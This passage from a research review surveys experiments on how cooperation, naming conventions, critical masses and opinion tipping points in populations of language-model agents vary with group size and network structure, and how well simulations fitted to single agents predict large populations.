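Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy more successful users. Each user had an assistant defined by its model and by whether its prompt was cooperative or selfish. In each generation, the assistants played in random groups. Each user then looked at one other user and was more likely to copy that user's model and prompt if the other user had earned more. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations.

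| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Users with cooperative prompts, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Users with cooperative prompts, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

In the collective-risk game, the populations in the large groups scored 23%, no better than the 24% that a group of 64 scores when nobody contributes. Contributing nothing scores above zero because zero on this scale is the worst possible case, in which the group falls one contributor short and wastes all the other contributions.

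Within a public goods group, an agent that defects earns more than one that contributes. Cooperative prompts can therefore survive imitation only if the agents that have them tend to be in groups that earn more. Willis and colleagues suggest that this happens by chance in small groups. If half the population is cooperative, a cooperative agent in a group of 4 has a one in eight chance that its three partners are also cooperative. In a group of 64, the chance that all 63 partners are cooperative is practically zero.

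A second reason is that one agent is more likely to make the difference in a small group. Suppose half the agents in a population use GPT's typical cooperative program and half use its typical selfish one. In groups of 4, an agent with the cooperative program has a 37.5% chance of being the one that brings the group up to half cooperative. When it does, it earns 37 points over the 20 rounds, whereas a selfish program in its place would earn 20.5. Averaged over all groups of 4, the cooperative program earns 35.8 points and the selfish one 30.4. In groups of 64, the chance of making the difference is only 10%, and the averages are 30.3 and 30.6. The selfish program is now slightly ahead, so users will start to copy it.

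One of Willis and colleagues' checks fits this second explanation better. They raised the number of games each agent plays per generation from 4 to 16, which averages out luck in who plays with whom. Welfare in groups of 4 hardly changed (63%, 57% and 90%). If cooperative users had survived mainly because a few got lucky partners, the extra games should have hurt them.

The strength of imitation, meaning how strongly users responded to differences in earnings, mattered more. As it varied, welfare in the public goods game ranged from 49% to 71% in groups of 4 and from 1% to 19% in groups of 64. Small groups did better in all three games at every setting. The share of cooperative prompts predicted welfare poorly. Under the strongest imitation, only 12% of users in the four-agent common pool game had cooperative prompts, yet welfare reached 94% because most users had switched to Gemini's selfish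 strategies, which do well in that game.

These results come from a very simple setting. The programs are fixed, so an agent can't change its strategy when the stock collapses in a way its code doesn't cover. Agents also can't communicate, though in the collective risk game a short conversation about which half should contribute would remove most of the gamble. And with only two actions, no agent can cut its harvest by a third. Willis and colleagues present the results as signs of risk and of differences between models, and caution against using them as precise predictions.

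### Larger populations of small groups

A larger population can have the opposite effect from a larger group. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) kept groups at six agents in another version of the collective risk game, with language models choosing every move. Each agent started with 40 units and contributed 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of 120, everyone lost their remaining units with a probability that the experimenters set.

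Huynh and colleagues measured what each of five models earned in different mixes of models, and used those payoffs to calculate which model would spread by imitation. In a population of six, which is a single group, Qwen3-235B did best at every risk level they analysed. It contributed less than its partners, and within one group the agent that contributes less always earns more. At 90% risk, groups selected this way met the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random. In a population of 30 with random groups of six, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best at moderate and high risk, and its groups nearly always met the target. The winner changed once the population reached seven or eight.

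The larger population helps cooperation because agents also compete with members of other groups. A free rider that makes its own group fail still does better than its five partners, but worse than agents in groups that succeeded. Willis and colleagues used a large population in all their simulations, so their result shows the effect of larger groups within it. The Gemini result did not hold when imitation was weak or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the candidate models.

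The same experiments cast some doubt on whether the incentive calculations predict what models do. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units each, an equal share of the target, at every positive risk level, although contributing maximises expected welfare only when the risk is above 50%. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and doing so could only lose them money. A model that contributes an equal share whatever the risk might continue to do so in a group of 600, where its contribution hardly matters.

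That habit depends on the prompt, however. When Huynh and colleagues added a statement that only the agent's own cash payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3, and Gemini's fell from 20.0 to 1.4. An agent firmly instructed to serve its own user may follow the incentives much more closely.

Equal shares also leave no room for error. A group of six Gemini agents never missed the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group failed in 19 of 30 games, usually because the Qwen agent contributed nothing in the last round. Groups of Claude or Grok 4.20 agents, which contributed more than their share, could make up for the missing contribution. The risk grows with group size. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of skipping one contribution, a group that relies on exact shares fails about 6% of the time with 6 agents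 and about 45% of the time with 60. Larger groups need some slack in the target or a few agents that contribute more than their share.

### A collapse produced by the rules

Some collapses in cooperation would recur in larger groups because they follow from the rules of the game. Liu and colleagues ran a stag hunt with groups of 2, 3 and 5 agents. All agents in a group used the same model, and seven models were tested. Agents chose in turn and could see what earlier agents had reported. The simulator secretly reversed some agents' choices and used the reversed choices in both the public record and the payoffs.

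In a stag hunt with five agents and three hunters required, success fell from 97% when the simulator reversed one agent's choices to 12% when it reversed four agents' choices. These reversals can make a hunt fail even if the agents still trust each other. If all five choose stag and the simulator reverses three of them, only two hunters remain and the hunt must fail. Liu and colleagues therefore also counted the agents' original choices, and found that enough agents had picked stag in 78% of rounds with four reversals. Agents did become more cautious as the reports got worse, but gradually.

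If everyone chooses stag, the hunt can still succeed with up to 1 − m/n of the choices reversed, where m is the number of hunters needed and n is the group size. This limit is 40% when the hunt needs three hunters out of five, and it stays at 40% when it needs thirty out of fifty. If a group of fifty still needs only three hunters, the limit rises to 94%. These limits can be calculated from the rules, but finding out how cautious agents become in a larger group requires an experiment with larger groups.

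### People in large groups

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups would fail to provide public goods, partly because no one would notice one person's contribution. Experiments with people have mostly contradicted the strong version of this claim, but the results depend on what the experimenters held constant.

Isaac and colleagues compared groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 students. With the individual return fixed at 0.30, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than the smaller ones. At 0.75, group size made no discernible difference. When they lowered the return to 0.03 in groups of 40, contributions decayed to the low levels seen in small groups at 0.30. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, had already found that larger groups do worse when the individual return falls as the group grows.

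Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, linked four German laboratories so that up to 100 people could play together for ten rounds. Groups of 100 with an individual return of 0.04, and so a multiplier of 4, contributed 22.8% of their money on average. Groups of 8 with a return of 0.25, and so a multiplier of 2, contributed 26.9%, which was not significantly different. The researchers conclude that large groups can provide a public good about as well as small ones. Grouping their results by multiplier gives a comparison closer to that of Willis and colleagues.

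| Multiplier | Average contribution by group size |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20 people: 12.0%; 30 people: 10.3%; 60 people: 11.1% |
| 2.0 | 8 people: 26.9%; 100 people: 13.4% |
| 2.4 | 40 people: 19.0%; 60 people: 20.2% |
| 3.6 | 30 people: 25.6%; 60 people: 26.0% |

Group size hardly mattered between 20 and 60 people when the multiplier was the same, but contributions halved between 8 and 100. Weimann and colleagues attribute their results to the gap between the individual return and 1/n, the lowest return at which contributing benefits the group. They argue that a wider gap makes the shared gain from cooperation more obvious. With a multiplier of 2, the gap equals 1/n, so it shrinks quickly at first and then very little as the group grows. This would fit a size effect that is strongest among small groups.

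In *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019) studied groups of up to 1,000 people, with one decision a day for two weeks. They kept the multiplier at 10, so each person's return per unit contributed fell from 0.1 in a group of 100 to 0.01 in the group of 1,000. Average contributions were indistinguishable between the two sizes, though there was only one group of 1,000.

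Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, had the same people play in groups of 5 to 40. The benefit of cooperation stopped growing once the group reached 10 or 20 members. Cooperation was slightly higher in the larger groups, and about half the participants defected every time. But everyone played in the largest group first and the smallest last, so the same pattern would have appeared if people had become less cooperative over the months.

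In a public goods game, the share contributed equals welfare on the scale that Willis and colleagues use, so the results are comparable. With a multiplier of 2, people contributed 27% in groups of 8 and 13% in groups of 100. For the simulated users, the figure fell from 65% in groups of 4 to 4% in groups of 64. Much of that steeper fall probably comes from 2,000 generations of copying high earners, which ten rounds in a laboratory can't reproduce.

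In the experiment with up to 1,000 people, the information players received about others' contributions affected their behaviour more than increasing the group from 100 to 1,000 did. When groups of 100 saw the full distribution of contributions instead of the average, people moved towards giving everything or nothing. A larger game for language models may also have to give players different information. Huynh and colleagues' prompts list every past contribution by every player, which is practical for six agents. With a thousand agents, an experimenter would probably have to replace the list with a count or an average, which would change the prompt as well as the group size.

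## How do conventions and tipping points change with population size and network?

A larger group changes the payoffs in a public goods game. In the naming game, by contrast, an agent meets one partner at a time, earns the same points for a match and remembers only its last few encounters, however large the population is. Population size can therefore affect the outcome only through the way agreement spreads. Researchers have found that size can change which name wins and, in a few cases, whether any name wins.

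### How a convention forms

Suppose 24 agents with empty memories play the naming game with two names, Q and M. In each round, the simulator draws two agents at random, and each picks a name. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent remembers the names picked and its own payoff from its last five encounters. The prompt describes a two-player game and never mentions a population.

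In Ashery and colleagues' experiments, a Llama 3.1 70B agent that matched its partner in its first encounter kept its name 99.4% of the time. After a mismatch, it switched to its partner's name 97.3% of the time. Agents mostly copy their latest partner, and small departures from this rule determine which name the population adopts. For example, an agent that had mismatched twice and last met a partner who used M chose M 85% of the time. With the names swapped, so that the last partner used Q, it chose Q only 45% of the time. An agent with an empty memory showed no significant preference for either name, yet all 40 populations of this model settled on M.

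With ten names to choose from, populations of 24 agreed on one by about the fifteenth round in three of the four models. Each agent has a couple of encounters per round. Populations of 200 needed a similar number of rounds. In the classical naming game, where simple programs keep lists of names they have heard, the total number of encounters needed grows as N^(3/2), where N is the population size, according to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026). Each of those programs would therefore need about ten times as many encounters in a population a hundred times larger.

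### Planting agents that never change their word

To measure a critical mass, Ashery and colleagues started with a settled population by filling every agent's memory with successful encounters on one name. They then introduced committed agents that always used the other name, and looked for the smallest number of them that made the whole population switch, within 30 rounds for most models. The stronger name in the table is the one that populations chose more often when they started with empty memories.

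| Model | Population size | Committed agents needed to overturn the stronger name | Committed agents needed to overturn the weaker name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name on their own.

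The two ends of the 2% to 67% range come from experiments that differ in several ways. The 2% is one agent among 48, from three runs with a history window of three encounters. The 67% comes from ten runs with 24 agents and a window of five. With 24 agents, each additional committed agent raises the share by about 4 points, so the 67% can't be estimated more precisely than that.

The critical mass can also depend on the time limit. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated simple programs that adopt the majority behaviour around them, along with committed agents that move about the network. In many of their configurations, the committed minority always won if the simulation ran long enough, so the critical mass in such a system is the share needed to win by a deadline. This result may not carry over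 to Ashery and colleagues' agents, which don't move, but a 30-round limit may still be too short for an operator whose agents run for months.

In the human experiment by Centola and colleagues (2018), which used a similar game, committed minorities began to overturn conventions when they made up 21% to 25% of the group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold of 21% is close to that, while the other models' thresholds are well above or below it. Bin Tareaf planted minorities of 10% to 40% in populations of smaller models. Two models switched at 20%, two at 30% and three at 40%, and two others never switched. None of these values falls in the human range, but if Bin Tareaf tested only multiples of ten, a model recorded at 30% could have a true threshold of 25%.

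The human figure may not hold in other settings either. Ashery and colleagues cite estimates of 30–40% for changing gender conventions in corporate leadership, and cases where minorities as small as 0.3% changed how people use language.

### From chance to certainty

Flint et al. studied much larger populations by avoiding most model calls. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent has only 1,365 possible memory states. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word in every state, then simulated agents from these records. They did this for four models and eleven pairs of words from a benchmark of social stereotypes, and checked that the simulations closely matched direct runs of the models.

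As populations grew, one word in each pair won more and more often. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but as Flint et al. increased the population size, the share of agreeing populations that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100%. Beyond some size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. For Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", this happened with only two agents. For QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White", chance still affected the choice in populations of up to about 10,000.

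This is because early luck matters less in a large population. If 24 agents each pick one of two words at random, the share choosing the first word typically differs from 50% by about 10 percentage points. With 10,000 agents, it differs by about half a point. In the small population, a word that gets ahead early can spread to most agents' memories before any slight bias in how they respond has much effect. In the large one, neither word gets much of a head start, so the bias's effect has time to build up.

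Increasing the population size can also reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tend to settle on "gay". Testing one agent or a group of four would therefore have led to the wrong prediction for larger populations.

Even a run with 24 agents can settle on a different name than a larger population would. In Ashery and colleagues' experiments, populations of 24 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents settled on M in 26 runs and on Q in 14. Flint et al. didn't test Claude, but if it follows the same pattern as their four models, a large enough population would always choose M. A single run with 24 agents would then have about a one in three chance of settling on the wrong name, and the majority result of five runs would still be wrong nearly a quarter of the time. The number of agents needed also depends on the model. At 24 agents, Llama 3.1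 populations chose almost deterministically, while GPT-4o populations showed only mild preferences.

*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) also finds a shift from lottery-like to directed outcomes in naming games. The population size at which this happens depends on how much agents communicate and how strongly they adapt to what they hear.

This pattern has two qualifications. Large Llama 3.1 populations reached no agreement on two of the eleven pairs, "old" and "young" and "less" and "more", although small ones did. And the outcome is certain only for populations that start with empty memories. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out in its discussion of these results that the losing word can also be a stable convention, even if a large population never reaches it from empty memories. An operator who wants agents to use the losing word might therefore succeed by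 starting them all on it.

### Who meets whom

In all these simulations, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the same recorded models on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, where each agent meets only its neighbours. Every agent had four neighbours in the sparsest network. In the most uneven one, about half the agents had four or five, while a few hubs had up to 100.

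The same word usually won on every network in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair in which every population reached agreement. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, when all agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more. When each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. Adding agents made both results more certain, so a larger simulation in which all agents could meet would only have increased confidence in the wrong answer for the four-neighbour network.

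The network also affected whether populations agreed. Llama 3.1 populations of 1,000 or more never agreed on "young" or "old" when any two agents could meet, but always agreed when each agent had four neighbours. This difference disappeared when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours before every encounter, so the effect depends on agents meeting the same partners repeatedly.

Agreement usually took longer on sparse networks. When each agent had four neighbours, QwQ-32B populations took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to agree as fully mixed ones, depending on the word pair. With 16 neighbours per agent, they took at most 1.8 times as long. Llama 3.1 was again an exception, as its populations agreed faster on sparse networks for some word pairs.

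Passaro and colleagues then measured the critical mass in populations of 10,000, defined as the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of runs. On the most uneven network, the median was about 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest neighbours. An attacker who can choose well-connected positions therefore needs far fewer agents than one who can't.

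The next table shows the effect of the network alone, with committed agents placed at random. Each figure is a median over the word pairs, excluding cases where the convention collapsed without any committed agents.

| Model | Stronger word, everyone can meet | Stronger word, four neighbours | Weaker word, everyone can meet | Weaker word, four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
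| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, conventions were easier to overturn on the sparse network, whichever word the population had settled on. For QwQ-32B, this was clear only for the weaker word, and for Llama 3.1, the stronger word became harder to overturn. Using the critical mass from a fully mixed simulation would therefore have overestimated how hard it was to overturn conventions in most of these networked populations, but no single correction would work for every model.

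Some of Ashery and colleagues' findings held in these much larger populations. The stronger word still usually needed a larger minority to overturn it, and some Llama 3.1 conventions still collapsed on their own. It is harder to say whether the critical-mass percentages transferred. Llama 3.1 needed a minority of 42% in the population of 24 and a median of 23.7% in the fully mixed population of 10,000, but the words, time limits and definitions of success all differed. A test of transfer would need to measure the critical mass for the same model and words at several population sizes, which neither study did.

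Unlike real networks, these networks also have little clustering, meaning that an agent's neighbours are rarely neighbours of each other. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found that beliefs spread further on clustered networks than on random ones, because agents often needed several peers to endorse a claim before they adopted it. Passaro and colleagues also fixed memory at five encounters, but *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) reports that memory and network shape together determine whether groups of 16 agents converge or fragment.

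### When agents see the whole group

Larger groups also have more difficulty agreeing in another type of experiment, where each agent sees everyone's opinion. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions, such as "k" or "z". At each step, they showed one agent a list of all the others' opinions and asked which it wanted to support. Agents earned no points and had no memory of earlier steps.

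Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, so that 0 is an even split and 1 or −1 is full agreement. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first opinion roughly followed

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, from picking at random at β = 0 to always joining the larger side at very high β.

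Whether a small majority grows depends on whether β is above 1. Suppose 60% of agents hold the first opinion, so m = 0.2, and every agent reconsiders once. (In the experiment they reconsider one at a time, but the direction is the same.)

- With β = 0.8, each agent chooses the first opinion with probability ½[tanh(0.16) + 1], or 57.9%. The majority shrinks, and further rounds reduce it to 56.3%, then 55.0%, and eventually to an even split.
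- With β = 1.5, the probability is ½[tanh(0.30) + 1], or 64.6%. The majority grows to 70.6%, then 77.4%, and levels off at about 93%.

The threshold is β = 1 because tanh(βm) is close to βm when m is small, so each round multiplies a slight majority by about β.

A 93% majority is not full agreement. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a group will quickly become unanimous only if β is above roughly ½ ln N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. A rough count gives the same formula. An agent that reconsiders in a unanimous group breaks away with a probability of about e^(−2β). If all N agents reconsider, about N·e^(−2β) break away, which is less than one only if β exceeds ½ ln N. At β = 3, an average of about 0.1 agents break away in a group of 50 and 2.5 in a group of 1,000.

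Larger groups also had more trouble agreeing because, for most models, β itself fell as the list of opinions got longer. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this to agents getting worse at recognizing a weak majority in a long list. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the critical group size, above which agreement is unlikely in any reasonable time, at about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was above 1,000, the largest group they tested. When they started with 150 Llama 3 70B agents and split the group whenever it failed to agree, they ended up with smaller groups that did agree, including one of 25.

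This study first appeared in 2024 and used models that are now old. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with newer ones. For Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, β stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents. The threshold for unanimity still rises with N, but the decline in β that produced the low critical sizes seems to have been a weakness of the earlier models.

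Stronger conformity creates a different problem. The 2026 study used meaningful opinions, on which models have preferences of their own, and added a term h for that bias:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

If β is high and h is small, a group can get stuck on an opinion its agents would otherwise reject. Gemma 3 27B groups that started evenly split always moved towards "gender self-identification" and away from "biological sex classification". But when 90% of agents started with "biological sex classification", nearly all groups stayed with it. Groups could get stuck this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The bias tended to weaken in larger groups, which would make them more likely to get stuck.

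The researchers also added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50. The group switched to the stubborn agents' opinion and kept it after the researchers removed them. On renewable energy, where the model's bias was strong, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. For some opinions, adding stubborn agents equal to less than 10% of the group's size was enough to flip the group. Ashery and colleagues left their committed agents in place, so their critical masses do not show whether a convention would survive after those agents left.

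In these opinion experiments, unlike in the naming game, the prompt grows with the group, so a change in behaviour may come from the longer prompt. The naming game result is relevant to deployed systems whose agents deal with a few partners at a time, and the opinion results are relevant to those whose agents read a shared record of what everyone is doing.

### Agreeing on a number

Agents that see everyone's proposals can still fail to agree when they have more than two options. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in groups of 4, 8 or 16 a random starting number between 0 and 50. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short justification, read a summary of the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if at least two-thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the agents held the same number, which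 had to be one of the starting numbers. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number.

Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, even though no agent was trying to disrupt them. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. Most failed groups ran out of time. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 59.1% to 75.4% when the prompt didn't mention that malicious agents might be present.

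The agents could solve the task easily by all adopting the lowest starting number after the first round, but they would have to settle on that rule without being told to. The advice in the prompt was to look at what most agents were proposing, which is little help at the start, when there is rarely a majority.

Some of the decline with group size may come from requiring unanimity. As with exact shares in the collective risk game, a larger group has more members who could each spoil the result. The naming-game studies use a looser test, in which 95% or 98% of recent encounters must match, so a few stray agents don't prevent success. Both models in the number experiment are also small, and given the large gap between them, a stronger model might do much better.

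## Can a large population be predicted from the responses of single agents?

Flint et al. could simulate thousands of agents because they had recorded how a model responds to every memory an agent can have in the naming game. If this worked more generally, a researcher could query one agent in many situations, fit a simple rule to its answers and simulate a population of any size on a laptop. They could then test whether a threshold from a small game holds for a thousand agents without running all of them.

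*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, by the independent researcher Igor Itkin, describes a general version of this method and gives a criterion for when it should work. Most of its evidence comes from one model, DeepSeek.

### From one agent to an economy

Itkin's main example is EconAgent, a simulated economy in which each household is a language model that decides every month whether to work and how much to spend. Itkin rebuilt the market in code and asked DeepSeek for several thousand household decisions under varied conditions (3,000 of them cost $0.44). Itkin then replaced the model with two fitted curves, one for working and one for spending. Each curve has six parameters, which set how strongly the decision depends on things like the interest rate. Itkin fitted the curves only to individual decisions, so the behaviour of the whole economy is an independent test of them.

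Some published results can't be used to test whether single agents' responses predict a large population, because they don't depend on how the agents behave. EconAgent reproduced Okun's law, that unemployment rises when output falls, with a correlation of −0.92. Households that decide by coin toss produce a correlation of −0.998, because output in this simulated economy follows almost directly from the number of people working.

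The Phillips curve, a tendency for inflation to be higher when unemployment is low, does depend on what households decide. EconAgent's correlation between inflation and unemployment was −0.62. When DeepSeek had reasoned before each decision, fitted households gave −0.66 or −0.73, depending on the wording of the prompt. When it had not, they gave −0.43 or +0.04. Two related models gave −0.78 and −0.84. The correlation also became stronger as the population grew, from −0.34 with 20 households to −0.61 with 500 under one prompt. The correlation was fairly consistently negative as long as the model reasoned, but its size depended on the model, the prompt and the number of households.

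### What the agents can see

The simulation that takes the least compute replaces the whole population with one average agent, a mean-field approximation. Itkin argues that the accuracy of this approximation depends mainly on what the agents see.

If all agents see the same population-wide figure, only random differences between them remain, and these cancel out as the population grows. The prediction error shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, so a hundred times as many agents make it ten times smaller. If each community sees its own distorted signal, the distortions cancel only across communities, so adding agents to the same communities doesn't reduce them. If agents respond to their neighbours, the error depends on the network. In one of Itkin's simulations, the error grew with the population when agents also gained more connections.

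The effect of private signals, where each agent misreads the situation in its own way, is harder to predict. Suppose agents in a common pool game harvest 50 units when they think the stock is at 30%, 70 units at 50%, and 80 units at 70%. The stock is actually at 50%, but each agent independently reads it as 30% or 70%, with equal chances. The average reading is correct, and an agent with that reading would harvest 70 units, but the population harvests an average of (50 + 80)/2 = 65 units per agent. Adding more agents won't remove this difference, because a low reading cuts the harvest by 20 units while a high one raises it by only 10. The misreadings would cancel if the harvest rose linearly with the perceived stock.

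Let D be the change in an agent's response caused by its misreading, with mean m₁ and variance v₁. The random part of the error has a spread of √(v₁/N), which shrinks as agents are added, while the part caused by curvature stays at |m₁|. The two are equal at

N* = v₁/m₁²,

and beyond this size the error hardly improves. In the example, D is −20 or +10, so m₁ is −5, v₁ is 225 and N* is 9. For small misreadings with variance σ², N* is roughly 4A′²/(A″²σ²), where A′ is the slope of the response and A″ its curvature. The more curved the response and the larger the misreadings, the sooner improvement stops.

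DeepSeek's fitted spending response was nearly straight, with an N* of about 25,000, and the error for spending kept falling in simulations of up to 3,200 agents. Its working response levelled off at high values, with an N* of about 29, and the error in the probability of working stayed at 1.8 percentage points from 100 to 3,200 agents.

Two of Itkin's predictions failed for the working response. The error from private misreadings should have kept shrinking, but it levelled off at 0.018. The error from community signals should have fallen by a factor of 4 as the number of communities rose from 5 to 80, but it fell by a factor of 1.93. Curvature accounts for both failures, since the formula gives the same floor and a factor of about 2.0 without further fitting. But Itkin found this explanation after seeing the results. It is also hard to check that the predictions were made before the results,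 because Itkin committed both to the project's repository together.

N* is only a rough guide. The levelling-off point that Itkin read directly from the simulations was about 140 instead of 29. Across 13 sets of responses from models by five companies, the point ranged from about 140 to 100,000, so it has to be measured for each model. The effects of shared and community signals were more consistent, matching the predictions in 12 of the 13 sets.

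These tests compare a population of fitted agents with an average of those agents. They show when averaging is safe, but not whether the fitted agents behave like the language model they replace.

### Reproducing published simulations

Itkin also applied the method to seven other simulations, including the opinion game by De Marzo and colleagues. The table shows the remaining six.

| Simulation | What agents respond to | Outcome with fitted agents |
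|---|---|---|
| AgentTorch (epidemic) | Population-wide information when deciding to isolate; contacts for infection | Averaging worked for isolation but overestimated the peak of infections |
| Epidemic by Williams and colleagues | Own symptoms and town-wide infections | Reproduced the flatter curve and repeated waves |
| OASIS (social media) | A site-wide ranking, or feeds for each community | Averaging worked for the ranking; community feeds needed separate modelling |
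| LLMTraveler (commuters) | Their own past travel times | Travel times 4.7% from equilibrium; most models in the original were within 10% |
| AgentSociety (city) | Neighbours and past interactions | Averaging removed polarisation entirely |
| Smallville (25 characters) | Conversations with acquaintances | 11.4 heard about a party and 4.5 attended; 13 and 5 in the original |

These results match in pattern more than in exact numbers. Itkin didn't have Smallville's network of acquaintances, and the number of characters who heard about the party ranged from about 7 if each had four acquaintances to about 19 if each had ten. When anyone could talk to anyone, all 25 characters heard about it.

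The method failed on TwinMarket, a simulated stock market. The fitted traders followed trends and copied each other, as expected, but their market lacked TwinMarket's frequent extreme price moves. These appeared only when Itkin increased the effect of each trade on prices. The traders' responses were not enough to predict the outcome without an accurate model of the market around them.

### Checks against full populations

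A stronger test is to simulate the full population, with a language model running every agent, and compare the result with the prediction. Baumann and Starnini (2026) did this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, using networks of 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B, a small model. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after seeing how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. They queried the model 200 times for every combination of the number of accounts followed and the number that had shared the post.

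An agent's response depended on how many contacts it had, as well as on the proportion of them who had shared a post. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time, but when 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Simulations that used separate probabilities for agents with different numbers of contacts closely matched the full populations, including the tipping point at which a post reached half the network. Simulations that averaged over these agents were less accurate. On the most uneven network, their posts took off from almost no initial sharers, whereas the full populations needed between 6% and 15%. Giving every agent the response measured with 155 contacts also failed, so responses measured in one large group may not predict behavior in a network.

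The match is less impressive than it looks, because these agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. The experiment mainly shows that leaving out one relevant number can badly misplace a threshold. Including that number took a lot of computation, about two million queries per post.

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) fitted a rule to conversations instead of isolated queries. In most of its experiments, 32 agents with different personas exchanged written messages for eight rounds about a political statement or a maths problem. The rule predicts each agent's next yes-or-no opinion from its own leaning and the latest opinions of its friendly and unfriendly contacts. On new questions it was 75% to 86% accurate, giving equal weight to changes of opinion and non-changes. Chance would be 50%. A version in which agents responded to the group average was only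 54% to 73% accurate.

Accuracy fell to between 61% and 77% when the rule had to predict all eight rounds from the initial opinions. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since groups with identical agents, questions and networks often ended up in different states. The rule was better at predicting how often each kind of outcome occurred, with an average error of 3 to 5 percentage points. This may be the more useful prediction for setting a safety limit.

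In the largest comparison, in *APS*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran up to 10 million agents through eight rounds of news about a fictional subway attack. They measured error as a distance between the predicted and actual distributions of opinions, with zero meaning identical. The error for a stand-in trained in advance on the language model's answers rose from 0.166 with 10,000 agents to 0.264 with 10 million. They used a different language model for the runs with a million agents or more, but the error also rose between the two sizes run on each model.

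Their own method keeps querying the language model during the run. In each round, it queries a sample of agents, copies their answers to similar agents and checks some of the copies. This cut the error to 0.014 with 10,000 agents and to 0.094 with 10 million. The run with 10 million agents needed about 210,000 queries instead of 80 million.

These errors matter most near a tipping point. Suppose a fitted rule adds an error of up to ε in each round, and each round multiplies the existing error by at most L. Itkin shows that the total error after T rounds is at most ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1). If ε is 1 percentage point and L is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2 points. If L is 1.2, the bound passes 100 points within 20 rounds and no longer limits the error. Near a tipping point, small differences grow, so L is above 1. Baumann and Starnini also find that errors in the measured response are amplified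 most at the tipping point. A fitted population can therefore be accurate in most conditions and still put the tipping point in the wrong place.

### Critical group size as a limit of perception

In the opinion game by De Marzo and colleagues, β, which measures how strongly agents follow the majority, fell for most models as the list of opinions grew longer. Itkin repeated the measurement on six models and argues that β fell because the models had difficulty reading the list. When 75% of the listed opinions were the same, agents followed the majority at every group size. Only slight majorities lost influence in longer lists. When Itkin added the exact count of each opinion to the prompt, GPT-4o's β stopped falling.

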